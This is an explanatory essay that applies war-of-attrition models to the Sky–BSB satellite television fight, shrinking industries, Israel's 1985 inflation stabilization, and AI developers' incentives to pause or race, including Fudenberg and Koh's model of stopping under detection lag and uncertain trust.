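Suppose two identical companies each lose *c* a month while both stay in the market. If one leaves, it gets nothing, and the other gains a prize worth *V*. If a company always quit on a known date, its rival could win by waiting until then. In the equilibrium where the two behave alike, each therefore quits at an unpredictable time, like the duelists with silent pistols.

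A company will leave its decision to chance only if quitting now and staying a little longer are equally good. Staying for a short time *dt* costs *c dt*. If the rival quits at a rate λ, there is a chance λ *dt* that it leaves during that time and the company gains *V*. The gain and the cost are equal when

λ*V* = *c*, or λ = *c*/*V*.

This concession rate stays the same throughout the fight because *c* and *V* do not change. Economists have applied the same reasoning to political parties that delay a reform, each hoping the other will accept the cost.

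If *c* is 1 and *V* is 20, each company has a 5% chance of quitting in any month. The chance that at least one of them quits is about 10%, so the fight lasts 10 months on average. Each company loses 10 on average, so together they lose 20, the full value of the prize. Each wins half the time, so its expected winnings of 10 only cover its expected losses. A larger prize doesn't help them, because they fight longer for it. About one in seven fights lasts more than 20 months, by which time even the winner has lost more than the prize is worth.

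Sky and BSB were on the air together for a little over seven months, and each lost an average of about £24 million a month. The formula gives an average fight of seven months if the prize is worth about £330 million. Sky later made more than that in two years, with profits peaking at over £300 million a year according to The Independent. With a prize that large, the formula would give a much longer average fight. But nobody in 1990 knew how profitable satellite television would become, and the two companies were far from identical.

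### The company that looks weaker

The formula gives strange results when the prize is worth more to one company than to the other. Suppose it is worth 40 to one and 20 to the other, and both lose 1 a month. Each company must quit at a rate that keeps its rival willing to stay. The company with the smaller prize needs a 5% monthly chance that the other will quit, while the company with the larger prize needs only 2.5%. The company with the larger prize therefore quits at twice the rate of its rival and loses two-thirds of the fights. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls this prediction implausible.

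Economists have found that a small change to the game reverses this result. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of being unable to quit, perhaps because its owner is too stubborn. Companies that can quit do so as the fight goes on, which makes it more likely that a company still fighting can't. Once a company is certain that its rival can't quit, it has no reason to continue.

The two companies must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same time, since otherwise one would give up before the other had reached that point. At the rates above, doubt about the stronger company would disappear after 92 months, and doubt about the weaker company after 184. The two dates match only if the weaker company quits at the start with 90% probability. If the chance of stubbornness is 0.01% instead of 1%, that probability rises to 99%.

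In this example, both companies know what the prize is worth to each of them. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, studies the case where each company knows only what the prize is worth to itself, but everyone believes that one company probably has less to gain. As the chance of stubbornness shrinks toward zero, that company almost always quits at once, even if the prize is actually worth more to it. The same happens if a distant time limit replaces the stubbornness.

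Companies in a war of attrition can gain by looking strong. In March 1990 Murdoch was prepared to bear Sky's losses for five years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight `Star Wars'* (1990). BSB's chief executive, Anthony Simonds-Gooding, told the newspaper, "We have huge resources." BSB had raised $2.15 billion and planned to spend $500 million on promotion over three years.

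It was hard to tell which company was weaker. BSB had far fewer viewers and larger losses, but it had wealthy shareholders. Sky was losing less, but its parent, News Corporation, owed more than 10 billion Australian dollars and was struggling to repay its short-term loans. Myatt finds that companies do fight when they are closely matched, or when the chance that one cannot quit is more than tiny. He also concludes from his result that the war of attrition alone is a poor explanation of long delays.

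### When costs are secret

One reason a company may delay quitting is that it doesn't know its rival's costs. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), each company knows only its own costs. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, and the less likely it is to leave soon. A company quits when the chance of outlasting its rival no longer justifies another month of losses. Companies with high costs reach that point first, so the more efficient company tends to survive.

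The example can show this if the secret is the value of the prize instead of the cost. Each company again loses 1 a month, but its value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A company quits when its rival's concession rate falls to 1 divided by its own value for the prize.

| Value of the prize to a company | Month in which it quits | Rival's concession rate at that time |
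|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10% a month |
| 20 | 7.7 | 5% a month |
| 30 | 25.5 | 3.3% a month |

The average fight lasts 6.7 months and costs the two companies 13.3 in total. The company that values the prize more wins it, and the prize is worth 26.7 to the winner on average. Fighting therefore uses up half of the prize's value on average, whereas identical companies with no private information use up all of it.

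Ryan Oprea, Bart Wilson and Arthur Zillante tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model in a laboratory, where people played companies in a market with room for only one. The less efficient company usually left first, and players left at about the times the model predicts. The results are good evidence that people can behave as the model assumes when the rules are clear. But the experimenters chose the range of possible costs, whereas BSB and Sky each had to guess how long the other's owners would keep paying.

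Companies may also fight because nobody knows how the market will develop. In Gieczewski's model, both companies can see current conditions, such as their market shares, but these change unpredictably. Each company keeps going until conditions become bad enough for it to quit. Gieczewski notes that publishing a company's accounts could end a price war caused by secret costs, but would make no difference to one caused by an uncertain future.

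Both kinds of uncertainty probably affected Sky and BSB. Neither company knew how many households would eventually pay for satellite television, or whether viewers would care about BSB's sharper pictures. News Corporation's share price more than halved in 1990 as investors learned how serious its debts were.

### Why many of these fights end in a merger

Two identical companies expect to gain nothing by fighting. If they merged on the first day, they could each get 10, half of the prize of 20. A merger can also cut costs. Within a year of merging, Sky and BSB had reduced their combined weekly losses from £11 million to about £1.5 million, according to The Media Leader. They no longer paid for rival advertising campaigns and duplicate overheads. Before the merger, they had also pushed up the price of Hollywood films by bidding against each other. Derek Brock, an analyst quoted by the Los Angeles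 Times (1991), said there had not been enough subscribers to support both services, and expected more people to sign up now that they had only one option.

Companies may still fight for a while because each hopes to get more than an equal share. In the example with secret prizes, a company whose prize is worth 30 expects to gain about 11 from fighting, so it would refuse an offer of 10. Accepting the offer also suggests that a company has a smaller prize, which encourages the rival to hold out for more.

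The talks between Sky and BSB show how reluctant companies can be to look weak. Murdoch had dinner with Peter Davis, the chairman of BSB's shareholder Reed, in July 1990, but they reached no agreement. In September a broker suggested meeting again, and Davis agreed only if Murdoch contacted him first. Murdoch needed a deal by then, so he made contact. BSB was also struggling to raise more money. The companies settled after three weeks of secret talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Satellite Firm's Operations Hit a Snag* (1990).

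BSB had lost the contest for viewers, but its shareholders still got half of the new company, British Sky Broadcasting. Murdoch's side owned the other half and was to receive 80% of the first £400 million of profit. Sky's managers took charge, dismissed most of BSB's senior staff, and kept Astra and the older picture format. The hope of such a settlement can prolong a fight, because a company can ask for a share only if it is still in the market.

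A merger helps the companies but may not help their customers. The Media Leader described the result a year later as a virtual monopoly of subscription television. The regulator, which nobody had consulted, said the merger seriously breached BSB's contract, which the regulator would end. Earl Ferrers, a government minister, told the House of Lords that there would have been even less choice if both companies had failed (Hansard, 1990).

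The management scholar Rita McGrath compares the merger to that of XM and Sirius, two American satellite radio companies that announced their plan to combine in 2007 after years of losses. Regulators sometimes block such mergers. Gilbert and Ratliff (2007), in *Sky Wars*, study the 2001 attempt by EchoStar, an American satellite television company, to buy its rival DirecTV. The two were the only companies offering satellite television across all of the continental United States, and the authorities blocked the deal in 2002. If companies expect regulators to forbid a merger, each has to outlast the other or coexist with it.

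### Markets that are shrinking

Satellite television was growing in 1990, but most theories of exit concern shrinking markets. In the model in *Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985), the larger of two companies with the same unit costs leaves a shrinking market first.

Suppose a large factory makes 3 units a year and a small one makes 1, at a cost of 1 per unit. Neither can reduce its output without closing. The price starts at 6 minus the number of units on sale, and falls by 1 each year. If both stay open, they start losing money after year 1. The large factory would lose money after year 2 even if it were alone, because it has to sell 3 units. The small one alone could make a profit until year 4.

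The large factory will therefore close by year 2 whatever the small one does. The small factory would lose only 0.5 by waiting from year 1 to year 2, and would then earn 2 by year 4, so its owner will wait. The large factory's owner knows this and closes in year 1, as soon as the losses begin.

Larger companies often have lower unit costs, which can reverse the result, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's examples suggest that the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly large. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990), companies can shrink gradually instead of closing. The larger one then cuts capacity first, until it is the same size as its rival.

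In *Exit from Declining Industries*, Lieberman (1990) tested these ideas on 30 chemical products. Small plants closed more often, and most of the companies that left were small, as one would expect if size lowers costs. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large companies with several plants were more likely to close. This supports the idea that large companies gain more by cutting output, but not the idea that they usually leave the market first.

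American movie theaters provide a test of whether companies stay open to outlast their rivals. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two competitors and applied it to theater closures from 1949 to 1955. Television reached some towns years before others, partly because the government stopped licensing new stations from 1948 to 1952, and these differences helped show how falling demand affected theaters' profits.

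Takahashi (2011), an earlier draft of a paper published in 2015, found that theaters losing money stayed open if they expected to outlast their competitors, because their profits would then rise. In markets with fewer competitors, theaters lost more from not knowing their rivals' circumstances. The published version estimated that strategic behavior delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years.

The estimate depends on the model, as Schmidt-Dengler's did for hospital scanners. Takahashi inferred the theaters' profits and the value of closing from the pattern of closures, because the data did not include them. An owner who stayed open out of attachment to the business, or in the belief that television was a fad, could appear to be waiting for a rival to close. The effect of television is easier to identify, because television arrived at different times in different places.

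### Whether AI developers are in such a fight

Some AI developers also lose large sums while competing with each other. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more cash than it took in through 2029. Two months later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, the year Anthropic expected to break even.

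These forecasts are now a year old, and revenue has grown quickly since then. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. An annual rate is usually recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is a poor guide to profit. Neither figure is audited.

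AI companies are also still expanding. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Unlike the theater owner in 1955, who stayed open and waited for the theater across the street to close, these companies are adding capacity because they expect demand to grow enough to use it.

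The owners of the leading AI developers also do not seem to lose by delaying a sale, as they would in a war of attrition, so the contest is currently closer to a race to build. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. If investors agree to that price, an owner who sold in March would have done better to wait.

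Growing demand does not rule out a war of attrition, because demand for satellite television was growing too. A year after the merger, Sky claimed that 2.6 million homes could receive its channels, but it still was not making a profit. In 1990 the market was growing too slowly to support two companies with such large costs. AI developers could end up in the same position if their revenue falls short of what they have already committed to spend on chips and data centers. Their customers can switch between services more easily than a household could change its dish, so several developers may be able to survive.

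If such a fight begins, the companies that rely on outside investors will probably look weakest, because Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI from the profits of their other businesses. Smaller developers have already given way. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI and paid to license their technology. These deals resembled buyouts and let investors recover some of their money instead of fighting on.

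Anthropic is expected to sell shares to the public in November 2026, which will require it to publish audited accounts and give its rivals a better idea of how long it can afford to lose money. By Gieczewski's reasoning, this could shorten a contest in which the companies are unsure of each other's costs. The accounts would matter much less if the companies keep spending because nobody knows how large the market for AI will be, which seems the more important uncertainty at present.

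## Israel's inflation and the delay of reform

Sky and BSB could end their losses by merging, but when a government spends far more than it collects, somebody has to pay higher taxes or receive less from the state. Political groups may all agree that change is needed and still delay it for years, each hoping that another group will pay. Economists call a reform that ends a large budget deficit or high inflation a stabilization. Israel carried out a well-known stabilization in July 1985, after several failed attempts.

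### Inflation and the failed package deals

Prices in Israel rose by 30% to 40% a year in the mid-1970s. In the first seven months of 1985 they rose at an annual rate of nearly 500%, according to *Generating a Sharp Disinflation* (Bruno 1986). Bruno was one of the economists who designed the 1985 stabilization program.

Israelis had ways to live with inflation. Wages rose automatically to make up for most of each price increase, with a delay that shrank from a year to a month by 1985, and many bank deposits were linked to the dollar. These arrangements also kept inflation going, because each price increase soon raised wages and other costs. The government's deficit was 12% to 15% of output, but it stayed fairly steady while inflation jumped, so it cannot explain the jumps by itself.

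In July 1984 a team that included Bruno outlined for the prime minister a plan very similar to the one Israel adopted a year later. An election that month left neither of the main parties, Labor and Likud, able to govern without the other, and they formed a national unity government in September. By then prices were rising by more than 20% a month.

The new government tried "package deals" with employers and the Histadrut, the trade union federation. The first, from November 1984 to January 1985, froze prices and taxes, and workers gave up a third of their automatic wage increase. Inflation fell to 4% or 5% a month. But the government had not cut its budget and import prices kept rising, so it had to let prices jump when the deal ended. Two more deals failed, and by the spring inflation was back at 14% a month.

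### The bargain of July 1985

By June 1985 Israelis expected a devaluation and were buying dollars, and the central bank's reserves were shrinking. On July 1 the government announced it would cut the deficit by $1.5 billion, about 7.5% of the country's output. It devalued the shekel by 18.8% and cut subsidies, which raised the prices of basic goods by 30% to 100%. After these increases, it planned to freeze prices, wages and the exchange rate together. It promised to hold the exchange rate only if wages stayed down, so neither the government nor the unions would have to show restraint alone.

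The Histadrut threatened a general strike but settled with the government only hours before it was due to start, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Agreement on Emergency Economic Program Averts a General Strike*. The table shows the main terms of the agreement.

| Side | What it gave up | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Automatic wage increases for about three months | A 14% raise in August, a one-time payment in September, further raises from the winter, and no wage cuts by decree |
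| Employers | The freedom to raise prices, including to cover the later wage increases | A pause in automatic wage increases |
| The state | Part of its subsidies and spending, and its plan to impose the measures by decree | Higher tax revenue, and $1.5 billion in extra American aid over two years |

The United States gave the extra aid on condition that Israel adopt a comprehensive plan. The state itself gave up little, since only about a fifth of the planned cuts fell on its direct activities and it later canceled a 3% cut in public sector wages. Savers also gave up little. The planners had considered a general tax on wealth, but parliament had passed a law protecting savings before the 1984 election, and only a two-thirds majority could repeal it.

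According to *The Economy*, a chapter of the Bank of Israel's annual report for 1985, prices jumped by 27.5% in July, as planned, and then rose by an average of 2.7% a month for the rest of the year and 1.3% a month in early 1986. Real wages fell by 11% in the second half of 1985, but by the time of the report they were higher than before the program. Unemployment rose to 7.8% in the summer and then eased. Two years later Bruno and Piterman, in *Israel's Stabilization*, found no visible ill effect on unemployment, but large wage demands were keeping inflation above that of other developed countries.

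### Why each side waits

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses a war of attrition to explain why a reform like this one can take so long even if it helps almost everyone. In the model, a government loses some of its revenue. It covers part of the gap by borrowing and the rest through inflation, which works like a tax but does more damage than an ordinary one. There are two groups, and both would be better off with an ordinary tax, but either can block it. The group that concedes pays more than half of the new tax forever, and the other pays the rest. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other.

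In a simplified example, the reform costs 100, of which the group that concedes pays 70 and the other pays 30. A group therefore saves 40 if the other concedes first. Inflation costs each group between 0 and 4 a month, with every amount equally likely.

As with Sky and BSB, a group concedes when its monthly loss from inflation, *c*, equals λ × 40, where λ is the other group's concession rate and the saving of 40 is the prize. The next table shows when this happens.

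| Monthly loss from inflation | Month in which the group concedes | Other group's concession rate at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10% a month |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7.5% a month |
| 2 | 10 | 5% a month |
| 1 | 30 | 2.5% a month |

As with companies whose costs are secret, those that suffer most give way first, so the rate falls over time.

A group that loses 1 a month to inflation would pay 70 if it conceded at once. If it follows the table instead, it expects to lose about 54, including the cost of inflation while it waits, so waiting is rational. But the average delay is 10 months, during which inflation costs the two groups a total of 20. Each pays 60 on average, compared with 50 if they had split the cost equally on the first day.

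In the full model, the government's debt grows while the groups argue, so the reform becomes more expensive. A group concedes when

λ(2α − 1)/*r* = γ(θ + ½ − α).

The loser pays a share α of the new tax and the winner pays 1 − α, so the winner saves 2α − 1 of the tax every year. Dividing by the interest rate, *r*, gives the present value of these savings. On the right, γ is the part of government spending that inflation finances, and θ is the harm inflation does to the group per unit of revenue raised. The group also pays half of that revenue. The right side subtracts α because the group does not pay the loser's share until it concedes. The growing debt raises both sides in the same proportion, so it cancels.

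If θ is less than α − ½, the right side is negative, and the group never concedes because it is better off living with the deficit than losing. Alesina and Drazen suggest that something like this happened in France in the 1930s. The country had large deficits without high inflation, and its parties had still not resolved the dispute when the Second World War began.

### What makes the delay longer or shorter

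A more unequal split makes both groups hold out longer, because winning saves them more. In the example, a split of 90 to 10 raises the average delay from 10 months to 20, and a split of 60 to 40 lowers it to 5. With an equal split, neither group gains by waiting, so the reform happens immediately.

The delay also depends on neither group knowing the other's costs. If both knew which of them suffered more from inflation, that group would expect to lose and could save itself months of inflation by conceding immediately. Greater uncertainty has two opposing effects on the delay. When costs vary more, some groups suffer a great deal and concede early, but every group also has more reason to hold out in the hope that the other will concede first. Alesina and Drazen show that the second effect is stronger under certain conditions on how incomes vary and how inflation affects rich and poor. It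 is slightly stronger in the example, where narrowing the range of costs to between 1 and 3 shortens the average delay from 10 months to 9.

Protection against inflation lengthens the delay because each group loses less while it waits. If Israel's automatic wage increases halved both groups' losses, the average delay in the example would be 20 months.

By contrast, a crisis that doubles both groups' monthly losses halves the average delay to 5 months. Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli argued in 1993 that a crisis can leave a country better off by bringing the reform forward. But in this example the groups lose twice as much a month for half as long, so the total loss is still 20. A crisis helps only if it cuts the delay by a larger factor than it raises the monthly loss. This is more likely if the crisis weakens one group in particular and makes that group realize it will lose.

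Foreign aid prolongs the dispute if it makes waiting easier for everyone, and shortens it if the donor pays only after a reform, as the United States did in Israel.

### Evidence from other countries

Alesina and Drazen's clearest historical example is France after the First World War. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising everyone's income tax by 20%. Conservatives preferred taxes on goods, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a tax on wealth. Together they blocked the proposal, and France did nothing for eighteen months while inflation rose and money left the country. In 1926, after the right had gained power, a program much like one that had failed in 1924 succeeded. It raised taxes on goods and cut tax rates for the rich.

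A few well-chosen cases cannot show that the theory holds in general. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested it on a large sample of developed and developing countries from 1960 to 2003. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit was above 4.75% of output or its inflation was above about 14%, the thresholds for the worst quarter of cases.

Countries reduced their deficits more after a crisis, and strong governments reduced them most. In the year after a deficit crisis, countries with a directly elected president cut the deficit by about 3.4% of output, and countries without one cut it by about 1.5%. Governments whose party also controlled the legislature made larger cuts too. Reforms were more likely just after an election. International Monetary Fund programs had a weak effect at best.

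Some of the improvement after a crisis would have happened anyway, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. The difference between strong and weak governments is better evidence, because both had crises. That difference fits a war of attrition in which the opposition gives up sooner when it has little power to block a reform. But strong governments might also act faster for simpler reasons, such as needing fewer people to agree.

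Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. Hamann and Prati studied countries where inflation was above 40% a year, and found that attempts to stop it were more likely to succeed when inflation had been higher. But the chance of a reform did not rise over time. Alesina and colleagues read the theory as predicting a rise, and accept Hamann and Prati's suggestion that countries had learned to live with inflation. The result may not count against the theory, since the concession rate in the example above falls over time. Drazen and Easterly found that the countries with the worst inflation later improved relative to others, but found no such pattern for deficits or growth.

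A crisis can also make a reform unpopular. *Structural Reforms and Elections* (Alesina, Furceri and colleagues, 2020) found that voters punish governments for reforms made while the economy is shrinking, and often reward them for reforms made while it is growing. Voters seem to credit or blame a reform for current conditions, although its benefits take time to arrive. A politician who understands this might prefer to wait until the economy is growing, when there is less pressure to reform.

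### When people cannot tell whether they will lose

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik offered a different explanation in 1991, in which people vote against a reform because they do not know whether they will gain or lose from it.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform from which 60 will gain 5 each and 40 will lose 4 each. The country gains 140 in total. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose only 40 people know they will gain, and the other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each of those 60 expects to lose 1 on average, so they all vote against the reform. If a government imposed it anyway, 60 people would find that they had gained and would vote to keep it.

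In this explanation, better information or a believable promise to compensate the losers would bring the reform closer. Time alone does not help, because nobody is trying to outlast anyone. Alesina and Drazen considered the two explanations compatible, and a country could face both problems at once.

### How well Israel fits

Several facts support the war-of-attrition explanation. Israel rejected many parts of the July 1985 program before accepting them, and the main dispute was over how much labor and business should each pay. Automatic wage increases made the delay bearable. The reform came when inflation was accelerating and foreign currency was running out, which fits the idea that crises help bring about reform. But an earlier crisis in October 1983, when bank shares collapsed and inflation jumped, did not produce a comparable reform.

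Other facts fit the war-of-attrition model less well. In the early 1980s Israelis disagreed about what was causing inflation, as Alesina and Drazen acknowledged in a 1989 version of their paper, so some of the delay may have come from doubt about what would work. They also argued there that the program differed from earlier attempts mainly in placing a heavier burden on labor. The Histadrut accepted a large wage cut, but it lasted less than a year. Labor and Likud governed together, so neither side won outright, and American taxpayers paid part of the cost.

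Fernandez and Rodrik's explanation may fit the public better than the unions. The government planned to dismiss 10,000 public employees, and few could have known whether they would be among them. In a newspaper poll that Bruno cites, support for the program rose from 45% in early July to 64% in early August, as one would expect if people learned that they were losing less than they had feared. The Histadrut, however, knew what its members stood to lose and bargained over it.

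### Agreeing on the goal but not on the split

An equal split may not settle such a dispute. In the example, a group that loses less than about 0.75 a month to inflation would reject the offer, because it expects to pay less than 50 in total by holding out. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the two groups is in this position. In that case the offer fails, even though both groups want the reform and would agree to split its cost if neither yet knew how much inflation would hurt it.

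Any agreement on shared restraint can fail in the same way. Two AI companies might both prefer a slower race and still disagree about what each should give up. The leader would want both to stop now, which would preserve its lead, while the other would want time to catch up first. In Alesina and Drazen's model, the group that suffers more from delay concedes first and pays the larger share of the cost. If the same holds for AI companies, the one that worries more about the dangers will face more pressure to accept the worse terms.

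## The 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Thousands of people signed it. They called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if developers could not arrange it quickly.

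The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue. Developers and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also wanted new regulators to track large collections of computing power. As precedents, they pointed to society's restraint over human cloning and over experiments that can make viruses more dangerous.

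Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29. The total reached 27,565 by May 5. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. They also included at least three scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the heads of two smaller developers, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not sign.

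### How developers replied

None of the leading developers paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the date on the letter.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said he had refused to sign because only the signatories would have stopped. He said a pause needed the whole world, including China, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips and data centers would keep improving and many more people could afford to build powerful AI when the pause ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

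In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not commit them to stopping anything.

### From Davos to a dropped pledge

Hassabis and Amodei returned to the question in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered "I think so," according to Transformer's newsletter report *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

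On a panel with Hassabis, Amodei said that AI might outdo people at everything in one or two years. He said he would prefer the five to ten years that Hassabis expected, but could not slow down while rival countries were building the same technology, because an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

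Amodei was talking about slowing down, and only Hassabis endorsed a full pause. Transformer attributes the remark that going more slowly "would be better for the world" to Amodei, but the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript attributes it to Hassabis. Neither offered to go first, and it is easy to support a pause that depends on everyone else agreeing.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, whether or not other companies stopped. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

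### Two developers who can stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the Davos remarks and ask why developers who would all like to stop find it hard. In their model, two identical developers improve their AI at the same speed until they choose to stop. The model treats stopping as permanent because a developer that gave up its teams and infrastructure might find it too expensive to rebuild them.

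A developer's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either one continues developing, a disaster can permanently end both developers' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced technology, so a developer that stops alone remains in danger. Once both stop, the danger ends and each keeps earning money from what it has built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer's profit starts at 1 a year, grows at a rate of 40% for each year of its own progress, and shrinks at a rate of 30% for each year of its rival's. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, starts at zero and rises by 0.1 each year. The interest rate is 10%.

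A developer that believes its rival has just stopped and will advance no further can raise its future profit at a rate of 40% a year by continuing, but it risks losing everything at a rate equal to the hazard. It should therefore stop when the hazard reaches 0.4, in year 4. This point is the frozen-rival threshold. The hazard averages 0.2 over the four years, which adds up to 0.8, so the chance of a disaster by then is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%.

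A company that owned both developers would stop much sooner, in year 1, when the hazard reaches 0.1 and the chance of a disaster so far is 5%. It would gain nothing when one developer took profit from the other, so a year of progress by both would raise its total profit at a rate of only 10%.

At the start, stopping together is worth 10.5 to each developer if they do it in year 1 and 7.6 if they do it in year 4. Each would have had 10 if neither had begun. The race leaves both worse off than not starting, although both fully understand the danger.

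### Why neither developer goes past year 4

If each developer immediately sees when the other stops, the technology does not pass the frozen-rival threshold in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by working backward, much as in the hospital example.

Suppose first that one developer has already stopped and the other reaches year 4. With its rival frozen, the remaining developer would increase the danger faster than its own profit by making any further progress, so it stops immediately.

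Suppose both developers are still active in year 4. If one stops, the other sees this, becomes the only active developer, and stops too. So a developer can end the race at once by stopping. If it continues instead, its best outcome is for its rival to stay at the year-4 level, since a more advanced rival would take more of its profit and could prolong the danger. Even then, continuing is worse than stopping, so both developers stop.

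The developers can stop without a treaty or punishment. Each only needs to see the other stop and know that the other is rational. The proof also works for more than two developers, because each stop triggers the next until all have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh also find a lower limit on how far the technology goes. The most advanced developer never stops before the point where it would stop if its rival had made no progress. In the example, both limits fall in year 4, so the developers stop then in every equilibrium. In other cases the limits differ, and one developer may stop before the other.

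The upper limit is later when profit depends more on being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the value of the market grows at 30% a year, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% a year. The frozen-rival threshold comes after one year if the developers always split the market equally, and after about three and a half years if a one-year lead brings 73% of the market.

### When news of a stop arrives late

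If a developer stopped training its next model, its rivals might not learn of it for some time. This detection lag puts the first developer to stop at a disadvantage, because it loses customers and remains exposed to a disaster while its rival continues unaware.

To see how large the disadvantage is, suppose the race has passed the frozen-rival threshold. The hazard now stays at 1, so a continuing race would end in disaster after a year on average. The growth rates and interest rate are the same as before, each developer currently earns 1 a year, and news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive.

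| What happens | Value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Both developers stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the developer continues until it finds out | 5.0 |
| The developer stops now, and the rival continues until it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both continue until a disaster | 1.0 |
| The developer stops now, and the rival never stops | 0.7 |

Both developers would do best if they stopped now, but giving way second is worth 5.0 and giving way first only 3.2. They are therefore in a war of attrition, like Sky and BSB, and each may hold out, conceding at some rate.

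The war of attrition is shorter when each developer learns quickly that the other has stopped. The developer that holds out longer gains only what it can earn before it learns of the other's stop, which is very little when the lag is short. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the average distance the race runs past the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

If news of a halt travels very slowly, both developers racing forever is also an equilibrium. In the example, this requires an average lag of at least 22.5 years, the point at which stopping first is worth only 1, the same as racing until a disaster. With a hazard of 0.5 instead of 1, the lag must be at least 10 years. It is hard to imagine an AI company hiding a halt for that long, so slow news alone probably would not cause an endless race.

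### When the rival may never stop

Uncertainty about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each developer may be a type that never stops, and that neither knows the other's type. If both are willing to stop, either both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows.

When the expected stopping date arrives, a developer is tempted to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. With the numbers in the table, waiting for proof yields 5.0 instead of 10 if the rival has stopped, and 1.0 instead of 0.7 if the rival never will. Stopping on time is therefore better only if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is at least 5.4%. Stopping first is riskier and requires a chance of at least 11.7%, because it yields 3.2 if the rival is willing to stop and 0.7 if not, compared with 1.0 for racing.

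These two figures divide the developers' trust in each other into three zones:

- Below 5.4%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 5.4% and 11.7%, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever.
- Above 11.7%, two willing developers are no longer certain to race forever in any equilibrium, and the chance that they do falls quickly as trust grows.

One might expect faster detection always to help. But it also makes waiting and checking cheaper, which gives each developer more reason to let the agreed date pass. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 6% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

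| Average detection lag | Trust needed to avoid a certain race | Result with 6% trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5.4% | Stopping together is possible |
| One year | 7.4% | Every equilibrium is a race |
| Six months | 5.2% | Going first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race |

Cutting the lag from two years to one removes the chance of an agreement. Cutting it to six months helps, because a willing rival would soon learn that the other had stopped and would stop too. With a six-month lag, the chance that two willing developers race forever could still be as high as 75% if trust is 6%, but it is at most 5% if trust is 20%.

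Little trust is needed here because the hazard is so extreme that racing is almost worthless. If the hazard is 0.5 and the lag is two years, each developer has to believe there is at least a 28% chance that the other is willing to stop. Trust also doesn't help against a rival that will never stop, because the danger then continues whatever the other developer does.

Two of Hassabis's objections to the 2023 letter match these problems. He asked who would monitor a pause, which is the problem of detection lag, and he argued that only the signatories would stop, which is the problem of rivals who never stop. Anthropic's old pledge may have given other companies some reason to believe that at least one developer would stop, so dropping it probably reduced their trust. There is little evidence about whether they had believed the pledge, so the size of that reduction is unclear.

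### Which game a pause is

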